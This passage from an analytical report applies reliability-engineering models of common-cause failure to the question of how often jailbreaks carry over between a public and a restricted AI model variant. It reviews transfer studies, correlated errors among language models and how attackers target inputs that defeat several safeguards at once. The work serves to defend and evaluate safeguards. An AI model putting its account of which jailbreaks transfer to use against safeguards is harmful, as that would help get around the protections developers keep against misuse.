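If better defences raise the score of a pair of sensors from 40 to 75, β falls from 10% to 2%. The chance that both fail then drops from 0.00108 to about 0.0003, even though each sensor's own chance of failure, Q, is still 0.01.

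Equipment that tests itself also scores better. Two components exposed to the same cause don't always fail at the same moment, and a frequent self-test may reveal the first failure in time for someone to prevent the second. The annex therefore divides the points into X, for defences that self-tests make more effective, and Y, for the rest. The score is X + Y for failures that self-tests miss and X(Z + 1) + Y for failures they detect, where Z ranges from 0 to 2 and rises with the thoroughness and frequency of the tests. For a pair of sensors with X = 30, Y = 20 and Z = 1.5, the first score is 50, which gives a β of 5%, and the second is 95, which gives 2%.

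Monitoring plays a similar role for AI models. Someone who has a jailbreak for the public variant still needs time to get access to the restricted one and try it there. If the developer detects the jailbreak and repairs both variants in that time, the coupling does no harm on the restricted side. A jailbreak published with full instructions leaves the developer almost no time to do this.

The scale itself doesn't carry over to language models. IEC (2010) describes the annex as a method for hardware-related common-cause failures, and its highest β is 10%, even for a pair with hardly any defences. Two copies of the same program given the same input usually fail in the same way, so their β can be close to 100%. The point values also rest on engineering judgement about industrial equipment, and that field has more than one set. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, from the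 Norwegian research institute SINTEF, covers Humphreys' method as well as the IEC's. A developer could borrow the questions about separation, diversity and procedures, but would have to use actual jailbreaks to work out how many points each answer should get.

### Counting jailbreaks with the alpha-factor model

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause defeats every component in the group. This simplification is harmless with two components but too crude with three or more, because a shared cause may defeat only some of them. Under Anthropic's June plan, for example, a jailbreak of the cyber classifiers could affect Fable 5 and the biology researchers' version of Mythos 5, but not the cyber partners' version, which runs without those classifiers.

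Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu proposed the *alpha-factor model* in 1987 to deal with such partial failures. It has become one of the most widely adopted common-cause models, according to O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause*, and NRC's database and software support it. An analyst counts failure events by the number of components that failed in each. If n₁ events involved one component, n₂ involved two and so on, then:

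αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here m is the number of components in the group, and αₖ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k of them failed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that testers try 20 jailbreaks on both variants. Eight work on both, nine only on the public variant, and three only on the restricted one. Each jailbreak must target something both variants are meant to block, because no safeguard has failed when a vetted user gets an exploit from a model without cyber safeguards. Under the NRC guide, reactor analysts must likewise state what counts as success before they can count failures.

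Twelve of the 20 jailbreaks affect one variant and eight affect both, so α₁ = 12/20 = 0.6 and α₂ = 8/20 = 0.4. The beta factor for the same data is higher, because it counts failures of components instead of events. The 12 single events produced 12 component failures and the eight double events produced 16, which makes 28 in all. The fraction that came from shared events is:

β = 2α₂ / (α₁ + 2α₂) = 16/28 = 0.57

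A developer who read α₂ as if it were β would underestimate the dependence by almost a third.

### Why direction matters

Both models assume that the components are interchangeable. This is reasonable for two pumps of the same make, but a public and a restricted variant have different safeguards and different users. In the invented data, 17 jailbreaks work on the public variant, and eight of these also work on the restricted one:

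P(restricted fails given public fails) = 8/17 = 0.47

Eleven work on the restricted variant, and the same eight also work on the public one:

P(public fails given restricted fails) = 8/11 = 0.73

The symmetric value of 0.57 lies between the two and is wrong for both. A developer who has just learned of a jailbreak on the public variant needs 0.47 to decide what to do about the restricted one. If vetted users report a jailbreak on the restricted variant, the developer needs 0.73, which is the chance that anyone with an ordinary account could use the same jailbreak.

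The consequences also depend on the direction in which a jailbreak transfers. When both variants have the same weights, transfer from public to restricted adds little to leakage, but transfer from restricted to public can expose the reserved capability to everyone. When the restricted variant is a more capable model, transfer from public to restricted matters more.

Both figures also describe a single jailbreak. Several may appear over a year, and only one has to work on both variants for both to fail. If five unrelated jailbreaks appear against the public variant in a year and each has an 8/17 chance of working on the restricted one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (9/17)⁵, or 0.96. At that rate, a developer should expect a shared jailbreak almost every year, even though most public jailbreaks fail on the restricted variant.

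The averages can also hide different causes. The next table splits the same 20 jailbreaks by the safeguard each one had to defeat. The numbers are again invented.

| Safeguard defeated | Works on both | Public only | Restricted only | Restricted fails given public fails | Public fails given restricted fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| Classifiers | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1/9 = 0.11 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
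| All jailbreaks | 8 | 9 | 3 | 8/17 = 0.47 | 8/11 = 0.73 |

In this example, a jailbreak that defeats refusal training on the public variant will very probably work on the restricted one, but a jailbreak that defeats the classifiers probably won't. The combined figure of 0.47 describes neither case well. It would also change if testers spent more time on classifiers, even if both variants stayed the same.

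Reactor analysts have a similar problem with pooled records, since a plant may have good defences against one cause of failure and poor ones against another. O'Connor and Mosleh extend the alpha-factor model to treat causes separately. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines another approach that builds failure causes into the estimates. The case for separating causes is even stronger for jailbreaks, because developers often know which layer a jailbreak got past, and what the variants share differs greatly from layer to layer.

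### What the counts can support

Staff at Idaho National Laboratory compile the reactor data for the NRC by searching licensees' event reports and equipment failure records from the commercial nuclear industry, then coding each event by a common procedure. Many plants run similar pumps, valves and generators for decades, so the records accumulate even rare double failures. Jailbreak data are much scarcer. Anthropic's public bug bounty yielded only two jailbreaks, too few to usefully estimate what fraction would work on a second variant.

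Twenty cases are still few. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.69 for the estimate of 0.47, and from about 0.43 to 0.90 for the estimate of 0.73. The difference between the two directions could also be chance. It arises only because nine jailbreaks work on just the public variant and three work on just the restricted one, and 12 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The difference between refusal training and classifiers in the invented table is large enough to show up in small samples, but the difference in a developer's real data may be smaller.

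The order of testing can also distort the counts. Far more people can reach the public variant, so testers will usually find a jailbreak there first and then try it on the restricted one. If they worked only in that order, they would never find the three jailbreaks that work on the restricted variant alone. The estimate from public to restricted would still be 8/17, but the symmetric β would rise to 16/25 = 0.64, and every jailbreak known to work on the restricted variant would also work on the public one, simply because of the testing order. The NRC guide devotes part of an appendix to how testing schemes affect estimates for reactor equipment. A fair estimate for a model pair needs some testers who start with the restricted variant.

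Analysts have to decide how to count jailbreaks that only partly work. The guide distinguishes a failed component from a degraded one, which performs worse than it should but still meets the criterion for success. The AI Security Institute's early results on Fable 5 would be hard to classify this way, because testers got single answers within hours but no reliable help with long tasks. Suppose two of the eight shared jailbreaks worked only partly on the restricted variant. The estimate stays at 8/17, or 0.47, if analysts count those two as full failures of the safeguards, and falls to 6/17, or 0.35, if they don't count them. Reactor analysts often give doubtful events a fractional weight, and half weight would make the estimate 0.41. Testers also have to decide whether five rewordings of one idea are five jailbreaks or one. If all five work on both variants, counting them separately makes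 the safeguards look much more closely linked.

Estimates can also be wrong because of which components are compared. The NRC has found that uncertainties in its modelling can lead it to overstate the potential for common-cause failure enough to affect decisions. Its staff saw a need for revised guidance on, among other areas, grouping similar components and failures that cross from one reactor unit to another. A developer might make the same mistake if it pooled jailbreak results from all its models and applied the resulting figure to a new pair whose classifiers differ, when most of the data came from old models with similar safeguards.

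Estimates for jailbreaks also go out of date quickly. A count that included the technique in the Amazon report would have been wrong as soon as Anthropic's new classifier was in place. Reactor operators also replace faulty parts, but they don't change the design of their pumps every few weeks.

Finally, the formulas treat failures as chance events. Nothing steers a pump toward failing in conditions where its backup would fail too, but an attacker can search for requests on which both safeguards are weak. A beta factor estimated from randomly chosen tests may therefore be far too low for such an attacker.

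## Why separately built safeguards fail on the same inputs

Having a different team build each safeguard seems to remove most of the human couplings between them. Software engineers have tried the same idea since the 1970s under the name *N-version programming*. Several teams write a program from one specification without talking to each other, all the versions run on every input, and the system acts on the majority answer. The case for it depends on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

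### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a statistical test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from every program.

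Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted reference program, counting any discrepancy as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. This total was ten times the figure of about 126 that the individual failure rates imply if failures are independent. The difference was 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

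All the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared education at one university does not explain them. Some of the faults came from the geometry of the problem. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student remembered only one of these cases. Two programs with this fault failed 231 and 37 times because the surrounding code differed, but the first failed on every input where the second did.

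Voting still reduced the average failure rate, from 0.0007 of inputs for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups would have been about 0.000001. The groups also varied widely, and some were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity*. Any particular group may therefore not be more reliable than a single program.

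Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They objected that its student programmers had worked casually, that 200 tests were too few, and that the task was too small for the versions to differ much. The specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in a later UCLA study. The critics also said the UCLA study had found hardly any identical faults in its six programs.

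In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests only screened programs that the students had already tested themselves. The UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ. The UCLA study also did not test whether programs failed independently. It counted identical faults, but two quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, ran that test on 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

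The reply is convincing on independence, but it does not settle whether more disciplined development would have weakened the correlation, because nobody had compared development methods on the same task. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they used.

### How variation in difficulty links failures

Some inputs are harder than others for nearly everyone, and this alone makes failures coincide. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this with a short calculation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. The calculation applies to any component that people build to a specification. Here the components are safeguards, and a failure means letting a harmful request through.

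Imagine all the safeguards that competent teams might build from one specification. For a given request x, let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee called θ the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers call it the *difficulty function*. If X is a request drawn at random from some stream of requests, a randomly chosen safeguard fails on it with the average difficulty:

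P(one fails) = E[θ(X)]

Now let two teams each build a safeguard without any contact. For one fixed request x, learning that the first safeguard fails reveals nothing about the second, so the probability that both fail on it is θ(x) × θ(x). The probability for a random request is the average of this square:

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²]

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging gives the result:

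P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the figure for independent failures. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every request that occurs is equally difficult. Two teams can therefore work in complete isolation and still produce safeguards that tend to fail together.

Suppose θ, the probability that a safeguard fails on a given attempt to get past it, is 0.01 for 95% of attempts and 0.5 for the other 5%. One safeguard then fails with probability 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0345. Two safeguards both fail with probability 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.5² = 0.0126. If their failures were uncorrelated, that probability would be 0.0345² = 0.0012, so double failures are about ten times as common as they would be without the correlation.

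Given that the first safeguard has failed, the probability that the attempt belongs to the hard 5% rises from 5% to 72%. The probability that the second safeguard also fails therefore rises from 0.0345 to 0.37. This corresponds to a beta factor, as described in the previous section, of about 0.35, even though the two safeguards share no staff, data or code.

Cybersecurity requests show why the same inputs might be hard for every team to classify. A programmer checking their own code and an intruder studying someone else's can ask for the same thing in the same words, so no team can reliably tell them apart from the text alone. Anthropic's patch after the Amazon report caused extra false alarms, which suggests that the reported technique closely resembled ordinary work.

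The calculation assumes that each safeguard is drawn independently at random from the possible ones. Fable and Mythos share the same refusal training, so they don't meet this assumption. The Eckhardt-Lee figure describes the better case, in which a developer has built two separate safeguards.

### Teams that find different things hard

The calculation also assumes that both teams find the same requests difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If the teams use different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function. For a fixed request, both safeguards fail with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging over requests gives:

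P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if requests that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, double failures are rarer than if A and B failed independently.

In the example above, suppose that each method has its own hard 5% of requests and that the two sets do not overlap. Each safeguard still fails with probability 0.0345, but the probability that both fail on the same request drops to 0.0006. That is about half what it would be if the failures were independent, and about a twentieth of what it would be if the safeguards were built the same way. However, the covariance is negative only if fewer than one in twenty of A's hard requests are also hard for B, which is a demanding condition.

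Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs. It was positive for the Knight-Leveson programs and negative for programs from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call theLATTER case "rather a contrived one" and see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Using two different but equally good methods should still help on average, because their difficulty functions will rarely match exactly. But if method B is much worse than method A overall, two safeguards built with A may do better than one built with each.

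A developer therefore has to measure the dependence, which becomes impractical when failures are rare. If two safeguards each fail on one request in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one request in 100 million. Confirming a rate that low with 99% confidence would take about 460 million requests without a double failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail.

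### When an attacker chooses the inputs

All these averages depend on which requests arrive. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a program's failure rate measured in one environment does not predict its rate in another. A safeguard's environment changes whenever someone starts choosing requests to defeat it.

An attacker who sends only requests from the hard 5% in the first example gets past one safeguard with probability 0.5, compared with 0.0345 for random requests, and past both with probability 0.25, compared with 0.0126. Defeating a typical pair then takes about four tries on average instead of about 79. Because difficulty is constant within the hard part, the two safeguards fail independently there (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), but this gives little protection when each one fails half the time.

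In the next table, the overlap between the hard requests of methods A and B changes from row to row, but each safeguard alone always fails on 3.45% of random attempts.

| Share of A's hard requests that are also hard for B | Both fail on a random attempt | Both fail when an attacker picks the weakest area |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0126 | 0.25 |
| Half | 0.0066 | 0.25 |
| One in twenty | 0.0012 | 0.25 |
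| None | 0.0006 | 0.005 |

Reducing the overlap from all failures to one in twenty makes random double failures ten times rarer, which is the rate expected if the safeguards failed independently. It doesn't reduce the chance of success for an attacker who can find the remaining overlap. That chance falls only when no overlap is left, and then it falls fiftyfold. In practice, though, a smaller overlap takes longer to find, which gives monitoring more time to detect the search.

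Tests on random prompts can fail to reveal a rare kind of prompt that usually defeats a safeguard. Suppose that θ is 0.9 for one prompt in a million and close to zero for all others. A developer who ran 46,000 random prompts would probably see no failures, and could correctly state with 99% confidence that the safeguard fails on fewer than one random prompt in 10,000. But an attacker who knew the rare kind would get past one such safeguard 90% of the time and past two, built separately by the same method, 81% of the time.

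Rarity in ordinary traffic is also a poor measure of how much harm an attacker can do. A universal jailbreak is in effect a method for making easily detected requests hard to detect. The disguised requests may almost never occur in normal use, but an attacker can produce one for nearly any harmful task.

Developers need to know the highest failure rate an attacker can reach with a given amount of skill, time and money, which averages over random prompts do not measure. Testing with an attacker is more useful, but the result applies only to the attacker tested. Anthropic's automated attacker, for example, ran on an older model, and a better one might find requests on which Fable 5's safeguards are weaker.

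### Correlated errors in language models

Refusal training and many safety classifiers rely on language models, which is another reason the same inputs may be difficult for both. Different developers train their models on much of the same public text and test them on the same benchmarks. Researchers have measured how much the models' mistakes overlap, mostly on programming tasks and exam questions. These results apply to safeguards only by analogy, because answering an exam question wrongly is different from being jailbroken, and the questions were not chosen to defeat two models at once.

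*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment, giving the original specification to AI coding agents instead of students. The 69 programs came from combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million random tests, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common fault was again geometrical. Many programs drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

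Using programs from different agent systems helped only a little. Ron and colleagues compared pairs in which both programs had failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent system and in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different systems. As in 1986, voting was still worthwhile, and voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

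*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across twelve models and 224 programming problems, rather than a single specification. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

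Exam questions allow comparisons on a much larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used stored answers from two public leaderboards. Helm had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and one run by the company Hugging Face had those of 349 models to 12,032 questions. On Helm, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with 13%.

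Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes a pair of models agree. On Hugging Face, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and a shared base architecture, the nearest thing in the data to a shared base model, raised it by 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer raised agreement by only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

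Their measure covers only part of what matters for safeguards. It takes questions that both models got wrong and checks whether the wrong answers match. A classifier that either blocks a request or lets it through can miss a harmful request in only one way, so two classifiers that miss the same one always match. The important measure for these classifiers is how often both are wrong on the same request.

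A measure from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, takes this into account. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, and define it as:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than chance, and 1 means they agree completely. Observed agreement is calculated from the probability each model gives to every possible answer, so a slight preference counts for less than a strong one.

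Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers are each right on 90% of requests. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of requests and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they instead agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of requests. A moderate κ can therefore mean a large increase in double failures.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The causes are still unclear, but shared ownership cannot account for the result because the models in each pair came from different developers.

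In another experiment, nine models judged other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for differences in accuracy. If safety judgements work the same way, a classifier built from a model similar to the one it screens may pass harmful answers that the screened model failed to recognise as harmful.

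Goel and colleagues also note that researchers had proposed unlearning, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge, as a complement to refusal training. Later work found that the two have similar effects on a model's behavior. Methods that seem different may therefore have many hard requests in common, which would keep the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula positive.

Newer studies find that models share errors, but differ on how much a common origin adds. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates and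 reports that errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.59 between two different models and 0.91 between two answers from one model. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than others.

The studies suggest that failures are most correlated when both safeguards use the same model. They also suggest that the correlation is already high between unrelated models, and that a shared developer or base model adds a smaller and less consistent amount. Giving the public and restricted variants separate weights should therefore make shared failures less common than identical weights would, but many would remain even if the second safeguard came from another company. Direct tests of transfer are needed to show how far this holds for jailbreaks.

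*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence and recommends measuring independence again whenever a model changes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a first check that needs only the models' answers to ordinary prompts. They compress the answers of two models together and measure how much space this saves, since texts with similar structure compress better as a pair. Across 38 models, pairs with less structure in common chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks. Differences in what the answers meant predicted no further reduction, so two safeguards that word their refusals differently may still fail on the same requests. The average correlation was −0.22, which is strong enough to help a developer choose between candidate models but much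 too weak to show that any particular pair fails independently.

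## How far jailbreaks carry from one model to another

A transfer test takes jailbreaks that work on one model and tries them on another. Researchers have run such tests since 2023 on pairs ranging from unrelated commercial models to two training stages of a single model. Transfer rates are hard to compare because the studies count different things. Some report the share of harmful requests that a jailbreak unlocks on the second model, and others report the number of jailbreaks that pass a threshold on that model. Many also used small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without the classifiers that commercial developers add.

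### Models from different developers

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that jailbreaks can carry over from one developer's model to another's. The researchers developed jailbreaks on the small open-weight models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on five commercial models with 388 harmful requests.

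| Target | Requests answered without a jailbreak | Requests unlocked by at least one of four jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

Allowing four jailbreaks per request raises these figures. The best single short jailbreak worked on 47.4% of requests on GPT-3.5. On the other hand, the jailbreaks were not tailored to individual requests. When one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds adjusting each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, nearly all of them succeeded.

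Zou and colleagues suspected that their jailbreaks worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled it. All five commercial models are now long out of date, so the study mainly shows that jailbreaks can transfer between different developers' models, and that their success varies greatly with the target model.

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tried 1,500 jailbreaks on current commercial models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Each jailbreak combined techniques from a pool of 67, most of them adapted from public sources. The team assembled 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if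 it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. To save money, the team first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and dropped those that succeeded on fewer than four.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen ones | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
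| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The last figure is a statistical lower bound, with 95% confidence, on what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists among attacks of this kind. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI wrote that $58 bought an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. The full report contradicts this, because it lists no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

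These totals limit how many of the chosen jailbreaks could have broken both weaker models. Since 385 of the 500 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini, at least 385 + 231 − 500 = 116 must have worked on both, though perhaps in different domains, and at most 231 could have. Therefore, between 30% and 60% of the chosen jailbreaks that were universal on Grok were also universal on Gemini, and at least 50% of those universal on Gemini were also universal on Grok. This is a lot of transfer between two companies that share no weights or safety staff, but it need not mean that their models have the same weaknesses. Even if the failures were independent, about 178 jailbreaks would have worked on both models, because so many worked on each.

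None of the 448 jailbreaks that were universal on Grok 4.5 reached the same threshold on either of the two stronger models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak can still unlock individual requests without being universal. FAR.AI's automated graders also missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers identified, mostly on Grok and Gemini. If such misses are spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of a domain's requests to score 75%.

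The test also covered only fixed jailbreaks, not attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which Timm and colleagues consider particularly effective against well-defended models. The UK's AI Security Institute had more success with GPT-5.6, finding universal cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI disclosed in the system card, according to the security vendor Penligent. Both results can be right, because the testers used different attacks and may mean different things by "universal". In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user carry out a harmful process over many interactions. FAR.AI's test sent a single message with at most a few scripted follow-ups, and did not run the models as agents.

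The zeros have a further limitation for a pair such as Fable and Mythos, because FAR.AI tested each service as customers receive it, with all its safeguards on. If a jailbreak overcame Fable 5's refusal training but a classifier then blocked the answer, the jailbreak counted as a failure. It might still work on a restricted variant without that classifier, so Fable 5's result is weak evidence of how Mythos 5 would have done.

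Claims made in July 2026 that a single technique works on every model remain unconfirmed. FAR.AI's results show that techniques already in wide circulation, and many combinations of them, do not reliably break every leading model. The results do not refute the claims, because a universal technique could exist outside the 67 techniques FAR.AI combined.

### Models that represent text similarly

If Vicuna's resemblance to GPT-3.5 explains the high transfer between them, making two models more alike should make jailbreaks transfer better. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), a later version of the study by Angell, Brinkmann and He, tests this. The researchers first measured transfer across 20 open-weight models and 33 jailbreaks. Transfer was higher when the jailbreak was strong on the first model and when the two models represented harmless text in similar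 ways.

This correlation could have other explanations. For example, two models might resemble each other because their developers used the same safety data, and that data might be why jailbreaks transfer. The researchers therefore trained one model in each of three pairs, the student, on the other's answers to harmless requests. They included the student's own refusals in the training data so that it would not lose its safeguards. The student never saw the other model's responses to harmful requests.

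Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two, on a measure that rarely exceeded 0.5 between any two models in the study. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then transferred better in all three pairs, whether the researchers took them from a standard set or developed them on the student.

This is good evidence that imitation increases transfer, and it makes shared safety data an unlikely explanation for the increase. It is slightly weaker evidence that the measured similarity causes the increase. Similarity rose sharply at the start of training and then levelled off, and the changes in transfer did not follow it closely. The researchers attribute the mismatch to measuring similarity at only one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. Training on another model's answers may also change a student in ways the measure does not detect.

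Jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks in ordinary language rely on representations that many models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of a particular model. An overall transfer rate for a pair of models therefore depends on which jailbreaks the testers included.

The choice of grader can also distort the rate. The researchers found that weaker automated graders often counted harmless answers as successes merely because the model had not refused, which leads to overestimates of transfer. FAR.AI's graders undercounted successes, which is one more reason not to compare the two studies' figures.

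Outsiders have difficulty measuring how similar two commercial models are, because the measure requires access to the models' internal activations. A developer has that access for both of its variants. Similarity is complete between two variants with identical weights, and it should be high between a public variant and a restricted one fine-tuned from it, at least at the start of fine-tuning. The next group of studies examines how quickly transfer falls off as fine-tuning continues.

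### Models with a common base

The sharpest drops in jailbreak success from one model to another come from work on images. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open-weight models that accept images as well as text. They tuned an image until it made a model answer harmful requests, then tried it on other models. Another AI model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how harmful and helpful the answers were.

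Every tuned image jailbroke the model or models it was tuned on, but none jailbroke any other model, even one with the same vision or language component. Images tuned on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues then tested for transfer between models that began training from identical weights, where it should be easiest.

| Difference from the attacked model | Rating on the second model |
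|---|---|
| Extra training data | Rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |
| Three passes through the same data instead of one | About 40%, against about 30% without the jailbreak |
| Training in two stages instead of one | No transfer |

The rating was about 87.5% on the attacked model itself. A few extra rounds of training on the same data were therefore enough to make an image jailbreak nearly useless. Images transferred well only when the researchers tuned them on eight models closely related to the target, and even then they failed on the model with two-stage training.

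Text jailbreaks probably do not behave this way. If they did, fine-tuning a restricted variant would protect it against most jailbreaks that work on the public one. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* offers an explanation for the difference. Language models receive text as a sequence of discrete units and handle those units in much the same way, while each vision-language model converts images into its own internal coordinates. An image tuned against one model works more like a change to that model's internal numbers, and the change does not carry over to a model that arranges its numbers differently.

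An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), supports this with experiments. Attacks on the internal representations of language models worked on the models they targeted but did not transfer to others. Attacks on the input of vision-language models did transfer to new ones, so the failed transfers of 2024 were not inherent to images. Users of a commercial service can change only what they send to it, and most of them send text. Studies of text jailbreaks are therefore the better guide to whether attacks will transfer between a public and a restricted variant.

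*One Leak Away*, cited earlier for its finding that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses, gives the most direct measurements. The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, each on five ordinary tasks such as following instructions, writing code and solving mathematics problems. They developed jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests on the original model and counted a jailbreak as successful only if it worked on both the original and the fine-tuned model. The figures below are averages over the eight original models, with the lowest and highest for any one of them.

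| Attack | Average success on fine-tuned models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, developed on the original model | 22% | 9% to 40% |
| Same method, developed with full access to the fine-tuned model | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| New method designed to transfer, developed on the original model | 76% | 63% to 89% |

With the standard method, an attacker who had access only to the original model achieved a little under half of what full access to the fine-tuned model would have given. With the new method, the attacker did better than that, still without access to the fine-tuned model. A developer who tested transfer with older attacks would have measured 22% and could have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning gave good protection.

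Further safety training reduced transfer only a little. Models that also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of teaching a model to refuse, had transfer rates 5 to 13 percentage points lower. Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data cut the rate by 3 to 16 points on the four model families tested.

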